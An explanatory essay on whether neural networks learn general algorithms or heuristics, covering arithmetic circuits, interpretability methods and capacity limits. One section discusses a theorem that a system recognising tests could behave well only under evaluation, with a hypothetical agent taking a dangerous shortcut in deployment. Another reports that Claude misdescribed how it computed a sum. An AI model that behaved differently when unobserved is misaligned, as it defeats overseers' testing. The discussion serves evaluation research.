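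Part of the explanation may be that small errors add up. A model that follows the correct method and gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. From the final answers alone, this would look similar to a failure of heuristics. But Malek and colleagues also saw models guess, or take shortcuts that work only on small problems.

They got clearer evidence by making well-known puzzles easier. One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The puzzle asks whether all the chameleons can become the same colour, and they can't. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but often failed on the easier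 versions, sometimes by repeating the solution to the original. Every model did better when the researchers rewrote the easy puzzles with a different story, in this case about football fans, so the models could do the reasoning but the familiar wording had led them to the wrong solution.

These results don't describe current models, which are much more capable than those Malek and colleagues tested. A model that can write and run a program can count words in a passage of any length, with the program supplying the general algorithm. But the testing method is still useful, because researchers can lengthen a task or remove its difficulty for any model.

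### What a failed or passed test establishes

If a network answers a valid question wrongly, it does not reliably compute the function, so it cannot be carrying out a correct algorithm without error. But it may still be using a general algorithm rather than an ensemble of heuristics. For example, the "greater than" rule is a general algorithm, and it gets every tie wrong when the task calls for "at least".

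The pattern of errors is more informative. A network that carries correctly but occasionally slips should make errors in all kinds of long sums, while the ten-rule adder makes them only where a carry travels too far. The test itself can also be flawed. Malek and colleagues mention another 2025 study of puzzles, which critics faulted for including some that had no solution.

A passed test rules out only the candidates that would have failed it. About 1% of the networks that Price and colleagues trained handled carries of at least 52 digits, so a tester who stopped at 40 digits might well have accepted them as correct. Testers know to try long carries because they know how addition works, but nobody has a comparable list of difficult cases for insurance claims.

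Even a complete set of tests would leave open which correct procedure a network uses, as with Levesque's Books B and D.

### Tests of alignment

The same limits apply to tests of whether an AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended goals or rules in every situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem with three assumptions:

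1. The tester observes the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible systems include some that respond to signs that they are being tested.
3. Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in others.

Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can show which of the two systems the tester has. The probability of any record of a test depends on what the tester does and how the system responds. Both are the same for the two systems, so each possible record has the same probability under either system.

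The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption and never uses the second. The theorem is essentially the earlier argument about finite datasets, applied to behaviour. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless. They can still find faults and give evidence about behaviour in the situations they cover.

The second assumption matters because it makes the third more plausible. We have no reason to expect an adding network to treat test sums differently, but a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, and the agent takes the safe path. In real use the guardrails are missing half the time, and the agent then takes a dangerous shortcut, which testing more layouts with guardrails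 would not reveal.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any action or set of actions. I is the information, in nats, that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose the only sign of a test is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real requests. Then I is about 0.005, so V is at most about 0.1. A system that misbehaved whenever the phrase was absent would misbehave in 55% of real requests, but also in 45% of tests, so the tester would soon notice. If the observations always reveal a test, I is 0.69 and the formula gives no useful limit.

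Testers can therefore learn more about ordinary use by making their tests look like it. If they succeed completely, I is zero and the test estimates the true rate of misbehaviour, as a held-out test estimates an error rate. But misbehaviour that occurs once in a billion requests will then be just as rare in the tests.

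## Whether looking inside the network can tell them apart

People outside Levesque's room can't see its instruction book, but anyone who has a neural network's parameters can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, and change any of those numbers while it runs. The numbers have no labels, however. No part of a language model with 8 billion parameters is labeled "carry", for example, so researchers have to guess what a part does and then test the guess.

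### Replacing the output of one part

The main test is *activation patching*. The numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input are its activations, and patching replaces them with the activations the same part computed for a different input. Nikankin and colleagues gave language models problems such as "226 − 68 =", where the answer is 158, and paired each with a random problem such as "21 + 17 =", where the answer is 38. They then ran the first problem with the activations of one part taken from the second. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the part matters for the answer. They scored each part by

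effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)],

where P is the probability the model normally gives an answer and P\* is the probability after the replacement. Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two fractions are 4 and 1, so the effect is 2.5.

Parts with large effects form a candidate circuit, and *faithfulness* measures whether that circuit is enough without the rest of the network. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all other parts with their averages over many arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the particular problem. They then divided the model's score for the right answer by its highest score for any answer. For the full model this ratio is 1, because they used only problems that the model got right. If the ratio is 0.50 when averages replace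 everything and 0.98 when the circuit alone works normally, the faithfulness is

(0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96.

The circuit found in Llama3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This doesn't mean the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. In the example, a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the right one, so the model would give that answer.

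### Heuristics in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues also studied Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with similar results. None of the four models had extra training on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position of the problem. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations, could find the answer only from layer 16 onwards.

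Each neuron in these layers computes one number and, in proportion to it, raises or lowers the scores of particular answers. For each operation, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. To find out what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation for every pair of numbers, multiplied it by the neuron's effect on the right answer's score, and listed the problems with the highest results. They compared this list with the problems that a proposed heuristic should cover, such as those whose first number is even. If the overlap was above 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

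For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond because 226 is even. A neuron that depends on only one of the two numbers often doesn't raise the score of any particular answer, but provides information to later layers. 158 ends up with the highest score because small increases from different neurons add up, not because any single neuron determines the result.

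Two experiments tested whether the model relies on these neurons. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on problems the heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. In the second, they took one problem at a time and switched off neurons from several heuristics that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

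Unlike the k-rule adder, Llama3-8B doesn't seem to fail because it lacks a rule. The problems it got wrong had slightly more heuristic neurons relevant to them than those it got right, but together these neurons supported the right answer slightly less. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from the first that was good at arithmetic to the last, the same kind of heuristics accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. They didn't replace an earlier method, or give way to a later one as memorisation does in grokking.

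This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but weaker evidence that the model has no general algorithm, because a neuron that responds to a simple pattern could also be one step in a longer procedure. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for types of heuristic that people can recognise. They also note that their models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

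### Other accounts of addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a stored entry for 6 plus 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

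This is much like an ensemble of range rules and last-digit rules. It works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, which is feasible for two-digit numbers. For 20-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be that close to a sum of around 10<sup>20</sup>, so these two paths alone are not a general algorithm.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in a replacement model, which imitates Claude's feed-forward layers with units that are easier to interpret, and then tested the results by intervening on Claude itself. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as school textbooks teach. A model's explanation of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it did so.

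Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account closer to the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In these models, each number has a position on a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add to 1.5 turns, which ends at the same point as 0.5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add to 0.95, the position of 95. The line separates sums such as 10 and 110, which lie at the same point on all four circles.

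Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing GPT-J's activations with ones calculated from the line and circles. The calculated activations raised the right answer's score by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real ones and 3.09 for activations fitted with a polynomial. GPT-J appears to construct the position of the sum in layers 14 to 18 and translate it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two positions into one, so how GPT-J does this is still unknown. They say the method may be only one of several in an ensemble, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

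Work on separate digits comes closest to the carrying method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that respond to one column of a sum, including in models that read three-digit numbers as single symbols. While a model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its last-column neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, which takes only its last digit from the second sum. In Llama3-8B, such replacements gave exactly the intended answer in 33% to 68.5% of sums, depending on the column.

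Their main experiments used only sums without carries. They report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but the carrying system and the k-rule adder both use separate columns. The two systems differ in how a carry gets from one column to the next.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the neurons do. Suppose a neuron responds whenever a sum ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads a position on the circle of period 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed GPT-J's most important neurons, the most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100, which are also the periods of the circles.

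The two accounts disagree about the order of the steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark hold that GPT-J first represents the whole sum and later neurons read the answer from that representation, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics. Someone could test this by changing the represented sum and checking whether all the later neurons change to match it.

Even if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, the procedure they describe isn't general in the sense of working for numbers of any size. 1,036 and 1,136 are at the same point on all four circles, so only their positions on the line distinguish them, and preliminary results suggest that GPT-J's line is too imprecise for accurate addition. Adding longer numbers would require more circles or another procedure for joining groups of digits. The experiments used only short sums, so they can't show whether a model has such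 a procedure.

Using the same neurons in many settings does not make a procedure general either. Claude's stored entry for a 6 plus a 9 is also active when the model predicts a citation's year from the journal's volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for a 9 plus a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons is used for written sums, computer code and word problems. But the carrying system and the k-rule adder also share a table of single-digit sums, and the k-rule adder still fails on long carries.

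A model could also use both kinds of procedure. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that exact computation may exist alongside the heuristics it describes, and that its methods do not identify a unique algorithm.

### Local rules on an Othello board

A list of local rules can be complete for a board game because the board has a fixed size, whereas addition has no largest input. In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces lies between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The pieces in that line then become the player's.

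Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations. If researchers change those activations so that the probes read a different board, the network predicts the moves that are legal on that board.

In 2024, researchers studying how the network computes the board state and the legal moves found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player moves to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule pushes the network towards representing the pieces on B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule is a heuristic in the strict sense because it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error.

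For legal moves, the researchers looked for neurons that recognise particular lines of pieces. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the layers recognised about 75% of them almost perfectly. Most of these neurons had little effect individually. Switching one off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so each rule is not stored in one decisive neuron. In the last layer, neurons of this kind instead made their moves less likely.

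The researchers thought Othello-GPT was most likely a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a short algorithm. The rule about A4 supports this view because it is sometimes wrong, as heuristics in an ensemble usually are. The 1,036 patterns support it less because they all come from the single definition of a legal move, applied to every square, direction and length of line. A network that recognised all of them perfectly would have a correct algorithm for this board, written out case by case.

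A transformer may be largely unable to update the board after each move, as a person playing through a game does. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and the board it works out in later layers after one move isn't available to the early layers when they process the next. Nikankin and colleagues mention the Othello result and note that heuristics could be enough for a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover every result in arithmetic.

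### How many explanations fit

Each of these studies starts from a proposed explanation and tests whether the network behaves as the explanation predicts. Passing these tests would identify the network's procedure only if no rival explanation also passed them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for rivals in networks small enough to list them.

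Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be written as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1".

Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They also started with two formulas and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each formula's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each formula.

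When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four inputs, so all the formulas give the same answers on every input. The result is still a warning about larger models, because a perfect match with one explanation is not evidence against another that would match just as well. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

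Some methods produce explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, without the proper statistical corrections, found what looked like brain activity related to human emotions. The paper describes a similar case in which a probe trained on the activations of a BERT model with random parameters could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The probe used differences between the texts that remain in the activations even when the network is untrained.

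The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised network and counting only results that exceed that baseline. For the arithmetic neurons, one could count how many neurons in a random network pass the 60% threshold. This criticism applies less to the experiments that switch neurons off, because a random network has no arithmetic accuracy to lose.

Experiments that switch off parts of a network can also mislead when several pathways are each enough to produce the answer, a situation the paper calls *overdetermination*. Switching off one pathway then changes little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

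### Different circuits for the same computation

Overdetermination can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to predict D. Some tests used common words and others used rare ones. To find circuits, they ran an automated search that removes connections as long as the model's output hardly changes. They ran it on five Pythia models with five sets of words, three times for each combination, which gave 75 circuits.

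The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but this may not mean that the models copy the words in different ways. Connections found only with one set of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. This can happen when either of two connections will do, because the search can remove whichever it tests first but must then keep the other.

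Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one signal and to answer from a memorised table when given another. In six of these models, switching parts off directly had already shown that the two tasks depended on different parts, and the researchers also found the difference when they searched for circuits. This is encouraging because copying is a general procedure and using a memorised table is not, but an ensemble of heuristics might be harder than a table to distinguish from a general procedure.

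Training the same network again also changes its circuits. He et al. examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten were at least 91% accurate at a task that involves working out which of two people received something. Two runs needed only one attention head to carry the answer, four needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads.

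In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) therefore looks for what stays the same across training runs. An *algorithmic core* is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. Schiffman trained three transformers to predict a four-state Markov chain. Their parameters had almost nothing in common, but each network had a core of three directions in its 64-dimensional activation space. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions but contained nearly the same information, and the way activations changed over time within each core matched the chain's true transition probabilities.

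Schiffman's method also recovered rotations in transformers that add modulo 53, without assuming them in advance. The rotations appeared when the networks grokked, but their frequencies differed between runs. With further training under weight decay, the networks added more rotations until they had almost all of the 26 possible ones. This lowers the penalty on squared parameters. If all rotations contribute equally, one rotation of strength 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, while 26 rotations of strength 1/26 add only 1/26 in total. So the penalty that helps remove a memorised solution can also spread the general one over many redundant copies.

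Six larger language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, each had a single direction that determined whether they used a singular or plural verb. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

That direction shows where the models store whether the subject is singular or plural, but not how they work it out. They could use a general grammatical procedure or heuristics such as relying on the first noun. Finding the same direction across runs doesn't settle this either, because every run may learn the same shortcut if the training data make it useful, much as BERT learned to use the number of rules in a logic problem.

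### Which differences matter

Two runs may use different heads, directions or rotation frequencies for the same computation. These differences are usually harmless, like those between two formulas for XOR or between Levesque's Books B and D. An engineer repairing a particular network would need to know which parts it uses, but the differences don't affect whether its answers are right.

Non-uniqueness matters for telling algorithms from heuristics when explanations that fit equally well predict different answers on other inputs. A researcher then needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, and an intervention can provide one even with a short sum. In 165 + 237 = 402, the last column gives 12, so the middle column receives an extra 1. If that 1 is removed in the carrying system, the middle column gives 9 and carries nothing, so the answer becomes 392. The k-rule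 adder still adds 1 in the left column because it checks the columns to the right directly, so its answer becomes 492.

He and colleagues give a lower limit on how many trials such an experiment needs. To establish a claim with a probability of at most α of asserting it wrongly, the average number of trials must be at least

ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the information, in nats per trial, that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. For their two networks with identical outputs, recording one interior unit gives roughly 0.18 nats per trial, hence the 17 trials, while recording only inputs and outputs gives zero.

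The test needed only seventeen trials partly because He and colleagues had built both networks and knew where to look. In a trained network, researchers must first find where a carry would be, and they have to consider every rival explanation rather than one. For instance, if the answer to the altered sum is 492, the network may be a ten-rule adder, or it may use carry-lookahead, which is a general algorithm. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether any rule is missing.

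Claims of this kind, which cover every case, can take many more interventions to establish than claims that something exists. When He and colleagues audited larger language models, they needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some small set of heads was enough, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to show that no pair of heads was enough.

An answer of 392 would be more informative, because it would show a carry signal passing from column to column. The signal could still fade over a long distance, as it may have done in the Neural GPUs that lost long carries. But a researcher could measure how much it weakens in each column and estimate how long a carry the network can handle without testing sums that long.

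## Whether restricting capacity forces the general algorithm

Restricting a network's capacity can make testing and inspection easier by leaving fewer candidates to rule out. A network without room for a table of sums can't be using one. A tighter limit might leave only a general algorithm by also excluding the k-rule adders, which lose any carry that travels too far.

### Machines with a known number of states

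The clearest results concern *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads one input at a time, and the input and the current state together determine its output and its next state. A machine that adds binary numbers from right to left needs only two states, "no carry" and "carry". If it reads the column 1 + 1 in the state "no carry", it writes 0 and moves to "carry".

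A binary k-rule adder is also a finite-state machine. Its states record how far the latest carry has travelled, so it has a "no carry" state and k others. The two-rule adder has three states, and it gets 7 + 1 wrong. In binary this is 0111 + 0001, and the carry from the rightmost column has to reach the fourth column from the right. The adder drops it after the third and returns 0.

Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can single out one finite-state machine among all others, because some larger machine would have given the same results and will behave differently later. A finite test can be enough, though, if the number of states has a known limit. Papazov and Flammarion use a theorem that if two machines with n and n′ states ever give different outputs, they do so on some input of at most n + n′ − 1 steps. For the two-state adder and the ten-rule adder, which has eleven states,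 this maximum is 2 + 11 − 1 = 12 columns, which is where the ten-rule adder first fails. So a tester who knows that a machine has at most eleven states can prove that it adds correctly at every length by trying all of the roughly 17 million pairs of 12-digit binary numbers, restarting the machine each time.

Chow published a more economical set of tests in 1978. Suppose the machine may have e states more than the two it needs. Each test then goes as follows:

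1. Put the machine into one of the two states. It starts in "no carry", and the column 1 + 1 takes it to "carry".
2. Enter one of the four possible columns.
3. Enter any sequence of up to e further columns.
4. Enter the column 0 + 0, whose output reveals whether there was a carry.

This takes at most 2 × 4 × 4<sup>e</sup> sums, because the longer sequences contain the shorter ones. With no extra states, eight sums of at most three columns are enough. With nine extra states, the limit is about 2 million sums, and with twenty it is almost 9 trillion. A small recurrent network that carries ten 16-bit numbers from one step to the next could have as many as 2<sup>160</sup> states, so nobody could test it this way.

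The limit on states makes a short list of examples enough to rule out every faulty machine. The limit alone doesn't force the machine to carry correctly, since the one-rule adder also has only two states and gets 3 + 1 wrong. If the limit is as tight as possible, the examples also determine the procedure, because any two machines that compute the same function with the fewest possible states are identical except for the names of the states. A two-state machine that adds correctly must therefore be the carrying machine.

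### Limits on computing time

Gold's theorem says that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Part of the difficulty is that a learner can't tell whether a program that hasn't answered yet is slow or will never answer. Papazov and Flammarion prove that the difficulty disappears if the learner knows roughly how running time grows with the length of the input. For example, it may know that the time grows no faster than some power of the length, without knowing which power. The learner then works by enumeration:

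1. List all programs in order of size, and set a counter C to 1.
2. Run the first C programs on every example received so far, with a time allowance that increases with C.
3. If any of them gets every example right in time, output the first one that does.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to C and go back to step 2.

As with Gold's learner, every wrong program ahead of the right one is eventually eliminated. From then on, the learner always outputs a correct program, although it cannot detect that it has reached that point.

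A second version of the result replaces the general limit with a rough upper bound, for each example, on the number of steps the computation took. Papazov and Flammarion imagine a robot that types a question into a terminal and times the reply. With these bounds, a learner can identify every computable function in the limit.

The order of the list excludes the ten-rule adder, because carrying is the shorter program and so comes first. The time limit only makes it possible to work through the list. It wouldn't rule out the ten-rule adder by itself, because that program is about as fast as carrying.

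Checking every program would take far too long in practice. Papazov and Flammarion's programs are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. With n states and three tape symbols, there are (9n)<sup>3n</sup> different programs. For five states that is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion programs a second would need 200 million years. The learner can save time by stopping early and outputting the first program it hasn't yet ruled out, but that program may contradict examples it has already received.

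### What practical restrictions limit

Developers have cheaper ways to restrict a network, and each one limits something different.

| Restriction | What it limits | Effect on the adders |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | How much the network can store | Excludes a large table long before the ten-rule adder |
| Weight decay | The sum of the squared parameters | Makes large parameters costly, but not small ones with many digits |
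| Bottleneck | How much information passes between two parts | One bit between columns allows carrying and the one-rule adder |
| Shared or recurrent layers | How many different steps the network can have | Excludes separate rules for each column, but not an eleven-state ten-rule adder |
| Short context | How far back the network can read | Can exclude carrying |
| Description length | Bits for the network and its errors | Favours carrying if no shorter program fits nearly as well |

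A short context can rule out the general algorithm or give it everything it needs, depending on whether the network can also read the digits it has already written. If the network computes each digit only from that column and the ten to its right, a carry that began further away can't affect the result, so the network can be a ten-rule adder at best. If it can also read its previous digits, one earlier column is enough. For example, if that column was 0 + 1 and the network wrote 0, a carry must have come in, so one must go out.

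### Training for a short description

Description length is closest to the enumeration method, because it favours short programs directly. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for recurrent networks that minimise

bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data, given the network.

For the first part, they wrote every unit, connection and weight in a fixed code, expressing the weights as fractions. The second part is the usual cross-entropy loss, measured in bits.

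*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) explains how penalising description length differs from weight decay. In a code that stores weights as fractions, a weight of 0.1 is 1/10 and takes about 12 bits, while a weight of 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes about 57. Weight decay penalises 0.02234 less because it is smaller. In principle, a network could store an entire dataset in the digits of one small weight, and weight decay would hardly penalise it.

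The length of a code changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to copies of networks and discards the networks with worse scores. They ran it on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

One task was to add binary numbers one column at a time. The search found a network that carries digits correctly, using the 400 pairs of small numbers in the larger training set. One unit adds the two digits and the incoming carry. Another halves that total and rounds down to get the next carry. The output is the total minus twice the new carry. For 3 + 1, the totals are 2, 2 and 1, the new carries are 1, 1 and 0, and the outputs are 0, 0 and 1. Read from right to left, the outputs form 100, which is 4 in binary.

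The network got all 62,500 test pairs right, and it is simple enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it correct for every pair of whole numbers. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, and the best got 79.4%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the genetic search could use a rounding function, which is just what carrying requires. Still, few other networks have both learned a task from examples and been proved correct for every input.

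The same method found exact networks for several *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by precise rules. One of them contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. The search failed on strings with two kinds of brackets, where every bracket must close in the right order. It returned a network totaling 148,497 bits. Lan and colleagues had built a correct network by hand that scored better on the objective, at 147,804 bits, but the search didn't find it.

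### Starting from the right answer

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the search, Abudy and colleagues started with networks that already solved six language tasks exactly and let a genetic algorithm change them under different penalties. For strings with one kind of bracket, the exact network took 113 bits to describe. With the description-length penalty, the resulting network was the same size and almost exactly right. With a penalty on squared weights, the network grew to 1,140 bits, and its loss on test strings was 10.7% above the best possible. With no penalty except a cap on size, the loss was 15.1% above the best possible.

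Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from the exact solution on three of the tasks, and the networks again moved away from it. Without a penalty, the loss rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. It rose more with penalties on the weights, though they tried only one strength of penalty here. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had reported a similar problem for a single language, where the correct solution was an optimum under description length but not under the usual penalties.

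This is compatible with grokking, where weight decay helps to remove a memorised solution because the general one is more efficient. The two solutions there differed greatly in the size of their parameters. A network that counts a's and b's, however, needs certain weights to be exact. To keep its count from one letter to the next, it multiplies the count by 1. If weight decay reduces that 1 to 0.99, the count after 50 a's is about 39 instead of 50.

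Minimising description length doesn't always select the exact network either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, Abudy and colleagues' search ended with a network of 327 bits whose test loss was 2.0% above the best possible. When they allowed only the weights to change, the search found a 490-bit network with no measurable error. The smaller network is 163 bits shorter, and its mistakes add only about 9 bits to the description of the training data. If that addition grows in proportion to the data, the exact network would have the shorter total description only with about nineteen times as much data. In a task based on a fragment of English, the chosen network gave zero probability to some correct continuations.

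A preference for short descriptions selects the general algorithm only if that algorithm is shorter than its rivals, or if the data include enough examples that the rivals get wrong to outweigh its extra length. The carrying algorithm is shorter than the ten-rule adder, which is why addition is such a favourable case.

### Small networks that repeat their steps

Another approach is to limit the number of parameters while allowing many steps of computation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small model of this kind, whose 27 million parameters form two networks that take turns updating an internal state. The paper also introduced a test called Sudoku-Extreme, with only 1,000 very hard puzzles for training.

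*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced this to a single network with two layers and 5 million parameters. The network stores a proposed answer and some working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles per round for up to 16 rounds, reusing the same two layers, so a puzzle passes through the equivalent of up to 672 layers.

This network solved 87.4% of 423,000 test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for the earlier model. Adding parameters lowered accuracy. It fell to 79.5% when the network had four layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the amount of computation about the same, and to 82.4% when separate networks handled the notes and the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such a small dataset, but has no theory of why repetition helps so much.

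These results show that the restriction improves generalisation, but not that the network learned a general algorithm for Sudoku. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks of this type failed only because they were stopped too early. They ran two of them on 1,000 hard puzzles for 512 rounds instead of 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one network and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. More than two thirds of the apparent failures therefore only needed more time, as one would expect of a procedure that works through a puzzle step by step. Krishna and colleagues analysed the first network in more detail and found that the puzzles it still failed to solve were no harder than the others by the usual ratings.

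*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the earlier, two-network model sometimes failed even on a Sudoku with a single blank cell, which a general algorithm for Sudoku would solve easily. On very easy puzzles, the model often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. It had been trained only on extremely hard puzzles, so an almost complete grid was unfamiliar.

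Inspecting the model hasn't settled what it does. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that it gradually improves a draft solution, and that recurrent networks do much better than networks of similar size that process the puzzle only once. But when they looked for a small set of internal features responsible for this, removing the 50 that seemed most important did no more harm than removing 50 at random. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists other researchers' attempts to make such models more reliable. Some add noise so that a stuck network can escape, and others train the network to settle on solutions.

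### Two positions instead of a hundred

Planetary orbits provide a test of limiting a model to a short context. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits accurately but did not apply Newton's law of gravitation when they trained it to output forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggested that this was because it could read too much of the past.

Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on its last two. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, then approximately

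next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to work out a formula like this one, but with a hundred positions it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

Liu and colleagues first switched to ordinary numbers for the coordinates, each of which the original transformer had treated as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols. They also added noise to the positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then trained transformers with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. With a context of two positions, the probes recovered 99.9% of the variation in the forces and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's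 dimensions. With a hundred positions, they recovered about 90% for the forces and 99.8% for the ellipse.

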